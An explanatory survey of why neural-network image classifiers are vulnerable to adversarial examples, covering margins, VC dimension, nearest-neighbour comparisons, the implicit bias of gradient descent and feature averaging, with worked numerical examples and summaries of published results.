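# Decision boundary complexity and adversarial robustness in neural networks: margins, VC dimension and Occam's razor

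## What are decision boundaries, margins and VC dimension?

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks classify many kinds of data very accurately, but a person who knows the network can often change the label it returns by altering the input so slightly that nobody would notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to return the right label under every alteration up to a stated size.

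Much of the research on why networks lack this ability is about geometry. If each input is a point in space, a classifier divides the space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Adversarial examples exist where the boundary is too close to the data. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argued that networks trained in the usual way have boundaries too simple to stay far enough from the data. They added that the more intricate boundaries needed to do so need not be more complex as measured by VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity in statistical learning theory.

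### Boundaries, margins and errors in numbers

Suppose a classifier h takes inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12, and returns "red" when the result is positive and "blue" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the boundary, which depends on how distance is measured. Under the l2 norm, a change of a in one coordinate and b in the other has size √(a² + b²), the length a ruler would give. Under the l-infinity norm, the same change has size |a| or |b|, whichever is larger. The points within l2 distance r of an input form a disc, and those within l-infinity distance r form a square. For an image, an l-infinity limit lets every pixel change, but only by a little. Sanyal and colleagues mostly use the l-infinity norm.

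For a straight boundary the margin has a closed formula, which *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives for the whole family of norms to which these two belong. One divides |f(x)| by the size of the weights (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for l2 margins and 3 + 4 = 7 for l-infinity margins. Four examples then have these margins:

| Example | True label | f(x) | l2 margin | l-infinity margin |
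|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 4) | red | 10 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| B = (3, 1.5) | red | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C = (0, 0) | blue | −12 | 2.40 | 1.71 |
| D = (1, 2) | blue | −1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Natural error is the probability of misclassifying an unperturbed example (x, y), where y is the true label:

R(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y )

Adversarial error at radius γ is the probability that some perturbation within that radius makes the classifier wrong:

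R_adv,γ(h) = Pr( there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ γ and h(z) ≠ y )

If the four examples are the only possible inputs and are equally likely, the natural error is 0. At radius 0.5, the adversarial error is 1/4 under l2, where only D is that close to the line, and 1/2 under l-infinity, where B is too. At l-infinity radius 1.5, it rises to 3/4. Adversarial error is never lower than natural error, because the permitted perturbations include making no change.

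These formulas compare the classifier's output with the true label. Some papers use a weaker notion of robustness. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), for example, calls a classifier robust at x with radius r if its output is constant on the ball of radius r around x. A classifier that returns "red" for every input meets that condition everywhere, even though it misclassifies every example with a different label. Low adversarial error requires the output to be both constant near the example and correct.

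The choice of norm matters more when the boundary is curved or the input has many coordinates. With a straight boundary, the ratio of the l2 margin to the l-infinity margin is fixed, at 1.4 in the small example. With a curved boundary, it varies from point to point. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows this with a parabola and a set of points that all lie at l2 distance 1 from it but at various l-infinity distances. For a linear classifier that gives equal weight to n inputs, the ratio is √n, or about 55 for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is why tiny changes to single coordinates can add up to a change larger than the classifier's margin.

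### How people obtain a classifier

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights. Standard training minimises the average loss on the unperturbed training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

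Adversarial training replaces each training example with a damaging perturbation of it. For weights θ, perturbation δ and radius ε, the goal is

minimise over θ the average of: maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( h_θ(x + δ), y )

Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible, so an attack algorithm searches for bad perturbations, and the training step uses the worst one found.

Two other classifiers are useful for comparison. A large-margin classifier is chosen to make the margins on the training examples large, as a support vector machine does with straight boundaries. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, without any optimisation. Sanyal and colleagues use it to simulate a large-margin classifier, and the four examples show why that is reasonable. The smallest l2 distance between examples of different classes,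 called the class separation, is 2.06 (from B to D). Any point less than half that distance from an example is closer to it than to every example of the other class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier has a margin of at least 1.03 on all four. No classifier can give both B and D a larger margin, because its boundary must cross the segment between them.

The original line left D a margin of 0.20. The line 2.5x₁ + x₂ = 6.75 raises the smallest l2 margin to 0.84, the most a straight line can achieve. Any line with A and B on its red side also has the whole segment between them on that side, and this segment passes close to D even though no other example lies on it. The nearest-neighbour boundary avoids this limit by bending. It has three straight pieces instead of one, and its smallest margin is about a quarter larger. However, a large margin on the stored examples does not guarantee the right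 label on a new input.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Learning theory studies whether a classifier works on new inputs. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a learning method chooses from, such as all straight lines in the plane, with either side labelled red. A class shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

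Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Three points that do not lie on one line have 2³ = 8 labellings. In two of them, all the points share a label, and a line that passes outside the triangle leaves them all on the same side. In the other six, one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, gives the argument in two cases. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, because any half of the plane that contains all three corners also contains the inside point. Any set with three points in a row also fails, because no line can separate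 the middle point from both its neighbours. Lines still have VC dimension 3, because the definition requires only that some set of three points can be shattered. In n dimensions, flat boundaries, or hyperplanes, have VC dimension n + 1.

A finite VC dimension guarantees that enough data will bring natural error down. Suppose some classifier in the class is right on every input, and the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. Then for any target error ε and failure probability δ, there is a finite number of examples, the same for every distribution, that lets a learner return a classifier with natural error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues characterised learnability by the VC dimension in 1989. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues,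 2026) summarises the later refinements. Hanneke showed that the best possible number for VC dimension d is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner instead aims for an error within ε of the best one's, and the denominator becomes ε².

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) gives a version with explicit constants, in which (8d·log(13/ε) + 4·log(2/δ))/ε examples suffice. For lines in the plane, with a 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 1,300 examples with natural logarithms and 1,900 with logarithms to base 2. These are worst-case figures, and real problems often need far fewer.

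If a hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples guarantees a low error with high probability for every distribution. The class notes prove this by contradiction. If m examples were enough for an error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.9, the average error would be at most 0.19. But the examples could be drawn uniformly from 2m points that the hypothesis class shatters, with each point labeled by a coin flip. After m examples, at least half the points remain unseen, and any prediction on those is wrong half the time on average, so the average error is at least 0.25.

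The guarantee covers natural error and does not automatically carry over to adversarial error. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the theorem for a general loss, where the sample size depends on the VC dimension of the sets on which classifiers incur that loss. For natural error, this equals the VC dimension of the class itself. Adversarial error counts a mistake anywhere in a ball around each point, which changes the sets and may change their VC dimension.

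### Four meanings of "simple"

Claims that robust classifiers must be complex, or that trained networks are too simple, often slide between different senses of the word.

One sense of simplicity is geometric. A boundary with fewer pieces is simpler, so a single line is simpler than the three-piece boundary above. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) instead measures the boundary's total size, which in the plane would be its length. Sanyal and colleagues mean something like this geometric complexity when they describe robust boundaries as "visually" more complex.

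Capacity, as measured by VC dimension, is a property of a whole class of classifiers. A class that contains only one classifier has VC dimension zero, however jagged that classifier's boundary, because it cannot shatter even one point. A claim that a network's boundary has a high VC dimension is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a classifier in a language fixed before the data are seen. This sense of complexity is the closest to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The straight line above takes three numbers to specify, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule takes eight coordinates and four labels, and its description grows with every example it stores.

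Finally, a classifier may be simple because it needs little computation. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which one input coordinate reveals the label, but a small perturbation can erase it. Reading that coordinate takes almost no computation, but a robust classifier must work out the label from the other coordinates, which takes exponential time by design.

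Even a basic rule can be simple in one sense and complex in another. A rule on the number line that returns red where sin(ωx + θ) is positive has two parameters and a short formula, and it takes little computation. Yet the class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency ω can match any labelling of suitably placed points. At high frequency, the boundary also consists of many separate points. For flat boundaries, requiring a larger margin lowers the VC dimension. According to the class notes, hyperplanes in n dimensions with l2 margin γ on inputs of length at most R have VC dimension min(R²/γ², n) + 1. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, this is 101, compared with 3,073 without a margin requirement.

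### The assumption that a robust classifier exists

If the classes overlapped or nearly touched, no boundary could keep its distance from both, and the lack of robustness would need no further explanation. Tsipras and colleagues described a task of this type, in which accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. Nakkiran sets that explanation aside for images because people appear to classify them robustly, and Sanyal and colleagues also argue that humans are robust classifiers. Neither paper tests people. Human vision is still a reasonable argument that a robust classifier exists, since one example is enough. But researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so human labels survive them partly by construction. A brain's success also does not show that a network of a given size could do the same.

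Class separation is a more direct reason to expect that a robust classifier exists. If any two possible inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart, the rule that gives each point the label of the nearest possible input makes no errors on inputs perturbed by less than r. Sanyal and colleagues cite measurements by Yang and colleagues as evidence that image classes are well separated in this sense. But the rule depends on every possible input, so no one can train it, and its existence doesn't show how complex a usable robust classifier has to be.

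Experiments on margins and the four-point example both suggest that boundaries farther from the data need more bends than the ones standard training finds. This is puzzling because learning theory and Occam's razor both give reason to distrust complexity. In learning theory, the reason is that a class rich enough to fit any labelling offers no assurance about new inputs. But this argument concerns the capacity of a class, not the number of bends in one boundary. Sanyal and colleagues construct a case in which the robust boundary looks far more intricate while the VC dimension stays essentially the same.

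## How much margin do trained networks leave unused?

Showing that a network leaves margin unused requires knowing how much margin was available. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives that amount for any set of training examples, under any norm.

### The nearest-neighbour yardstick

In the four-point example, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a margin of at least half the class separation, and the same holds for any training set. Suppose that training examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, and move a training example x with label y to a point z less than r away. If x′ is any training example of another class, the triangle inequality gives

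‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖x − z‖ > 2r − r = r > ‖z − x‖

So z is closer to x than to any example of another class. If some other example is even closer to z, it must also have the label y. The classifier therefore returns y everywhere less than r from x, and its margin at x is at least r. If 2r is exactly the class separation, no classifier can guarantee a larger margin at every training example, as with the four points.

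This guarantee does not extend to new examples. Let t be a test point, a its distance to the closest training example of its own class, and b its distance to the closest training example of any other class. A perturbation of size ρ can increase the first distance to at most a + ρ and reduce the second to at least b − ρ. The classifier is certain to be right as long as a + ρ < b − ρ, so its margin at t is at least (b − a)/2. If a is larger than b, the classifier gets t wrong without any perturbation.

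The four points of the previous section show how this can happen even when the classes are far apart. A new red example at (−1.5, 4) is 3.20 from the closest blue example, well over the class separation of 2.06. But the closest red example is 3.50 away, so the classifier labels the new example blue. Distance from the other class helps a test point only if a training example of its own class is closer.

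### Three networks and a picture

In the preprint of their paper, Sanyal and colleagues applied this yardstick to a two-dimensional problem. They scattered blobs of points over the plane, each blob belonging to a single class, and trained three networks to classify the points. The networks had 2 layers of 100 neurons, 2 layers of 1,000, and 4 layers of 100. All three used ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so their boundaries consist of straight pieces. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, they plotted the boundary of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for a large-margin classifier.

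The networks learned far simpler boundaries than the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose boundary left much more room around the blobs. A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain this, since a network with ten times as many neurons per layer also learned a simple boundary. However, Sanyal and colleagues showed the difference only in a picture and reported no measured margins, and two-dimensional blobs are very different from photographs.

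The preprint's abstract states that standard training biases networks towards simple boundaries, which may be less robust than complex ones. Sanyal and colleagues dropped that statement from the abstract of the version they published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept the conjecture that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn poor representations, meaning the transformed versions of the input on which they base their final decisions. The introduction still contains the remark about VC dimension.

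### Room between the classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured class separation in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some ImageNet classes). For every training image, they found the closest training image of a different class under the l-infinity norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

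They also trained networks in the standard way and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss. For each dataset they used an attack radius typical of the literature. The table compares the two sets of results. Its fourth column is half the class separation, and its last column combines the accuracy under attack on test images with the reported gap between training and test images.

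| Dataset | Attack radius | Class separation | Nearest-neighbour margin, at least | Training images a standard network gets wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 40% (smaller network), 14% (larger) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 96% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 93% |

On CIFAR-10, the network classified every training image correctly before the attack and, to the precision reported, none after it. Its margins on those images are therefore below 0.031, less than 30% of the nearest-neighbour classifier's margin of at least 0.106. On Restricted ImageNet, about nine in ten training images have a margin below 0.005, one eighteenth of the available margin. On MNIST, the attack failed on most images, so some margins may be much larger than 0.1, although a failed attack does not prove this.

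The CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, but again none under attack, even though every test image is at least 0.220 from the closest training image of another class. All these figures come from a single radius per dataset, so they give only an upper bound on the margins, which may be much smaller.

Class separation is the smallest distance between any two images with different labels, so a single bad label can reduce it to zero. Yang and colleagues left out three of SVHN's 73,257 training images when measuring it, because the dataset contains a duplicated image with more than one label and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. Because the separation is a minimum, most images are farther from other classes than the table suggests.

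Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurement and found almost identical separations for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also measured distances in the l2 norm and found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.83 apart, which allows a margin of 1.41.

### Why random noise misses small margins

Anyone who tested such networks with random noise, and not with an attack, would think their margins were large. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved why for a flat boundary at l2 distance m from an input with n coordinates. If one draws a point uniformly from the ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least m, then

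Pr( the point lies across the boundary ) ≤ ½ (1 − m²/δ²)^(n/2)

Only the component of the noise that points directly toward the boundary moves an input closer to it. In two dimensions, that component is usually a large share of the noise. With noise of up to five times the margin, 37% of the disc lies beyond the boundary. In many dimensions, a random vector's length is spread over all of them, so its component in any one direction is small. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, noise of up to five times the margin crosses the boundary with a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the margin, the probability is at most about one in ten million. The noise has to reach about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the margin before one sample in six crosses the boundary.

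Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a network on each, and attacked the test images. In the median problem, the attack succeeded on 90% of them. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations for each successfully attacked image. At least one perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of these images when the noise was up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, for 2.6% at five times the size, and for 41% at ten times.

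The last two rates are much higher than the bound for a flat boundary, even with 2,000 draws per image. Either the real boundaries bend around the images, or the attack often missed the closest boundary point, in which case the true margins are even smaller. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 coordinates. Attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images for two widely used networks, but noise ten times as large changed the label of only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

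Adding noise to the training images also does little to make networks robust. When Sutton and colleagues used large random perturbations, the networks lost considerable accuracy and remained about as easy to attack.

### Nearest neighbours between the training points

The measure used so far covers only the training examples. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how densely those examples must lie for the nearest-neighbour classifier to be robust wherever data can occur. They modelled each class as a manifold, a curve, surface or similar low-dimensional shape, in a high-dimensional space. The manifolds of different classes do not touch, and R is half the smallest distance between any two of them.

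Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that if every point of each shape has a training example of its own class within distance 2(R − ε), the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classifies every point within ε of the data. The formula for test points gives the same result, because b is at least 2R and a is at most 2(R − ε), so (b − a)/2 is at least ε.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared this with an idealised form of adversarial training, in which the learner is guaranteed to be correct within distance R of each training example and may give any answer elsewhere. Such a learner needs a training example within R − ε of every point, which is half the distance. The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional shape grows like (1/distance)^k, so halving the distance requires many more examples. For two parallel flat shapes, they proved that the idealised learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times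 as many examples, which is over a thousand times as many when k is 20. Real networks do not behave arbitrarily between training examples, so the result compares guarantees and does not predict how adversarial training performs.

The nearest-neighbour guarantee needs too many examples to be practical for most data. In one of their experiments, each class is a flat square with sides of length 20, and a grid of 225 examples puts every point in the square within distance 1 of an example. By their formula for such grids, a ten-dimensional version would need 10¹⁵ examples per class.

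In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, the training data do cover the shapes. In the first, the classes were two circles with the same centre and radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. They placed the circles in spaces with more and more dimensions. The available l2 margin stayed at 1, but networks with standard training became steadily easier to attack. The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same perturbed points correctly.

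In the second experiment, the two flat squares were 2 apart. Even networks trained adversarially at radius 1 made errors under smaller perturbations, while the nearest-neighbour classifier made none. This design suits nearest neighbours unusually well because both squares have the same grid of training points. Each point has a counterpart directly opposite, so the nearest-neighbour boundary runs exactly midway between the squares.

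A bigger problem is that most of these attacks targeted the networks, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting perturbations. This is a much easier test than attacking that classifier directly, and it can overstate its robustness. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on l-infinity perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. Yet any classifier's robust accuracy at that radius is at most about a tenth, because a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within that distance of every MNIST image, and a classifier can give it only one of the ten labels.

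Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built an attack for nearest neighbours that moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes. On MNIST it fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network. They think this partly counts in favour of nearest neighbours, because the altered images had begun to look like digits of the other class.

Their work also bears on which margin to measure. For two classes on concentric spheres, the boundary with the largest l2 margin is the sphere midway between them. The boundary with the largest l-infinity margin comes much closer to the inner sphere, and its l2 margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. A network that used all the available margin under one norm could therefore leave most of it unused under another.

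All these results assume that every input has one certain label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell contrast them with a result by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) about the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples. They showed that this classifier is not robust for a small constant k when the same input can carry either label. For example, suppose k = 1 and a tenth of the examples in a mostly red region are blue. The classifier then labels a small area around each blue example blue, and as data accumulate, every point in the region has such an area nearby.

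A vote among more neighbors removes the islands, but the number of neighbors k that guarantees robustness grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n) for n examples with d coordinates. The result does not specify the constant, but if it were 1, a vote on CIFAR-10 would need about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images.

### Room without accuracy

An obvious objection to using the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier as a yardstick is that it classifies photographs poorly. When Park and colleagues tested it on raw pixels, it classified 96.9% of MNIST test images correctly with l2 distances and 78.9% with l-infinity distances. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 35.5% and 18.2% respectively, compared with 10% for guessing.

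The l-infinity classifier has a margin of at least 0.106 on every CIFAR-10 training image, but it misclassifies about 82% of the test images because the closest training image to each of them belongs to the wrong class. Photographs of the same class can differ greatly in their pixels. Park and colleagues found images of the same class at an l-infinity distance of 1.0, the largest possible, while the closest images of different classes are only 0.21 apart.

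Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the pixel space, whereas Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier can have both because the classes are separated. The nearest-neighbour results do not establish Park and colleagues' conclusion, since one classifier's failure does not rule out others. Yang and colleagues' existence proof relies on a rule that uses every possible image, which the nearest-neighbour classifier matches only with unlimited data. However, Yang and colleagues' measurements cover finite datasets, and they acknowledge that images of different classes may lie closer together in the full distribution, though too rarely to appear in the test sets.

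A simple construction shows that accuracy and margins on the training images, at least, do not conflict. The modified classifier returns a training image's label at every point less than 0.106 from that image, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's label everywhere else. Patches around training images of different classes never overlap, so every training image has a margin of at least 0.106, which uses all the guaranteed room between them. Test accuracy cannot fall below the network's original 93.8%, because no test image is within 0.220 of a training image of another class. Storing the training images is therefore enough to give them large margins, but it does little for other images. A test image far from every patch is as easy to attack as before.

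Measuring distances in a learned representation can give high accuracy without robustness. When Park and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour classifier on the last internal layer of a standard CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy rose to 92.7%, almost equal to the network's own. Under attack at radius 8/255, or about 0.031, it fell to zero. *OCCAM* (2024) found that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet were well separated in the internal layers of several trained networks. But that separation does not guarantee a margin in pixels, because a tiny change in the image can cause a large change in the representation.

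The nearest-neighbour comparison therefore shows that there is room between the training images, which standard networks mostly leave unused, but not that a good robust classifier is easy to find. Yang and colleagues came closer to such a classifier by constructing proof-of-concept networks that are accurate and robust on some of their datasets, but they left open how existing training methods could produce one.

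## Why does standard training stop at small margins?

On CIFAR-10, the standard network in the last section used less than 30% of the margin available on its training images. This is compatible with proofs that gradient descent tends towards a large margin even though the loss contains no term for it, because the proofs and the measurements concern different margins. Gradient descent maximises a distance in input space when it trains a linear classifier, but in a network with several layers it favours a quantity that also depends on the size of the weights. This quantity can be large even when the boundary runs close to the data.

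A large network can fit its training examples in many ways. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions over others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats the lack of robustness as one consequence of this bias.

### Which margin gradient descent favours

Suppose a linear classifier f(x) = w·x is trained on labels y of +1 and −1 with the loss e^(−y·f(x)). This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after every training example is on the right side of the boundary. The updates then mainly improve the examples with the smallest y·f(x). If this value is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the loss on the first is about 22,000 times the loss on the second, so each update goes almost entirely to improving the first.

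In the limit, the weights point in the direction with the smallest l2 norm that still gives every example a correct output of at least 1. The closest example is then 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the largest l2 margin. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Soudry and colleagues. It also cites a newer result by Zhang and colleagues, that Adam instead approaches the solution whose largest single weight is smallest. By the margin formula for straight boundaries, that solution maximises the l1 margin, which measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Maximising the l-infinity margin would require minimising the sum of absolute weights, which neither method does.

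For networks, the corresponding theorem comes from Lyu and Li and from Ji and Telgarsky. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by a number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous with L = 2. Suppose gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a point where it classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss. The direction of the weights then converges to a stationary point of this problem:

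minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f_θ(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

At a stationary point, usually called a KKT point, no small change to the weights brings a first-order improvement, but the point may not be even a local optimum. The problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin, which is the smallest correct output divided by ‖θ‖^L. In a linear classifier, the output changes with the input at a rate equal to the size of the weights, so a large normalised margin means a large distance to the boundary. In a network, that rate depends on which neurons are active between the example and the boundary.

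### A large normalised margin with the boundary close by

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) consider d training points u₁, …, u_d in d dimensions. Each point lies on its own coordinate axis, √d from the origin, and half are labelled +1 and half −1. Two networks fit these points using one neuron per point. Each network adds the outputs of the neurons for the +1 points and subtracts the outputs of the others, returning exactly +1 or −1 on every training point. The networks differ only in whether a neuron's input must exceed a threshold before the neuron responds.

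The table compares them for d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change what the network computes, so the table uses the scaling that minimizes the sum of squared weights.

| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron j computes | ReLU(2u_j·x/d − 1) | ReLU(u_j·x/d) |
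| Sum of squared weights | 6,148 | 111 |
| l2 margin on every training example | at least 27.7 | at most 1.41 |

The network without thresholds has a normalised margin 55 times as large, but its boundary is about 20 times closer to the data. In that network, each training example sits exactly where all the other neurons begin to respond. Moving a +1 example by 0.036 along each of the 1,536 axes of the other class activates 1,536 neurons, whose small contributions together cancel the correct output. In the network with thresholds, an input has to move 27.7 before any other neuron responds. The nearest-neighbour classifier would have a margin of 39.2 on this data.

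This example does not show which network training produces. Vardi and colleagues' main theorem covers every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, whatever its width and initial weights. It assumes m training examples, each at distance √d from the origin, with at least a fraction c of them in each class. The examples must also be nearly orthogonal, in the sense that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two. Under these conditions, a single vector z, with length of order √(d/(c²m)), changes the network's label for every training example when it is subtracted from the +1 examples and added to the others. On the same data, a network with one thresholded neuron per example withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d.

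The gap therefore grows with the number of examples. If m is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, the length of z also stays bounded as d increases, while the robust network's margin grows like √d. For points drawn at random from the sphere, with m around √d/log d, the length of z is about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The vector z is a multiple of the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label. At a KKT point, a neuron's incoming weights are also a weighted sum of training examples, with positive coefficients on examples whose label matches the sign of the neuron's contribution to the output and negative coefficients on the rest. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from a +1 example cannot raise the input to any neuron that pushes the output up, and it raises the input to every neuron that pushes the output down. Vardi and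 colleagues also show that the network's output on every training example equals its label, so lowering the output on a +1 example by 2 takes it from 1 to −1.

Since z depends only on the training data, it works against every network that gradient flow might reach on those data. This agrees with the well-known findings that one perturbation can fool a real network on many inputs and that perturbations often transfer between real networks.

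The theorem cannot apply directly to CIFAR-10 because the dataset's 50,000 training images far outnumber the 3,072 coordinates of each image. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on random points of dimension d, with d between 100 and 1,000, and trained on up to d^1.5 examples, well beyond what the theorem allows. A single perturbation much smaller than √d still changed the label of every example whose output was close to the smallest, and at least 92% of the training set fell in this group. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

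### Clusters, and a direct comparison with nearest neighbours

Vardi and colleagues' theorem applies to training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples and to much larger datasets by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all examples in a cluster share a label.

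With about k·(ln d)² training examples, enough to include some from every cluster, any KKT network classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's prediction on almost any new example. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

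Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. When the clusters are tight, both label new examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a larger perturbation, of order √d. That classifier had large margins but poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas here it is both accurate and robust. A conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore cannot explain the network's small margin.

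The result applies to very high dimensions. Even with exactly perpendicular centres and tight clusters, its assumptions allow at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions. The predicted gap grows as the square root of the number of clusters, so with nine clusters it would be only a factor of about three, times constants that the theorem does not specify.

### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues showed that the trained network is fragile but did not identify what its neurons learn. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that the neurons learn the average of each class's cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this for a closely related setting in *Feature Averaging*.

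Four clusters are enough to see the effect. Suppose the red clusters are centred at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the blue ones at (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A network with one averaging neuron per class computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄)

and returns red when the result is positive. It labels all four centres correctly. But lowering the first two coordinates of the first centre by 0.25 and raising the other two by 0.25 gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), where both sums are 0.5 and the output is zero. This perturbation has l2 size 0.5. The centres of different classes are √2 apart, so a margin of 0.71 is possible. With 100 clusters, half of each colour, a change of 0.01 in each coordinate is enough, and its total size is 0.1. The available margin is still 0.71.

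Averaging needs smaller weights than the alternatives, which helps explain why the bias towards a large normalised margin favours it. For four clusters, the sum of squared weights is 5.7 with two averaging neurons and 8 with one threshold-free neuron per cluster. For 100 clusters, the sums are 28 and 200.

Li and colleagues proved that when gradient descent starts from small weights and the outgoing weights are fixed, each neuron's incoming weights approach a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. The trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/k), where d is the input dimension and k is the number of clusters, can make it misclassify almost all of them. The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k^10, which means roughly ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. This requirement is probably much stricter than necessary,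 because the neurons also learned the averages in their experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

Their result is also the closest theoretical match to Sanyal and colleagues' claim that standard boundaries are too simple. The averaging network's boundary is a single flat piece near the data, while the robust network's boundary has many faces because it separates each cluster individually.

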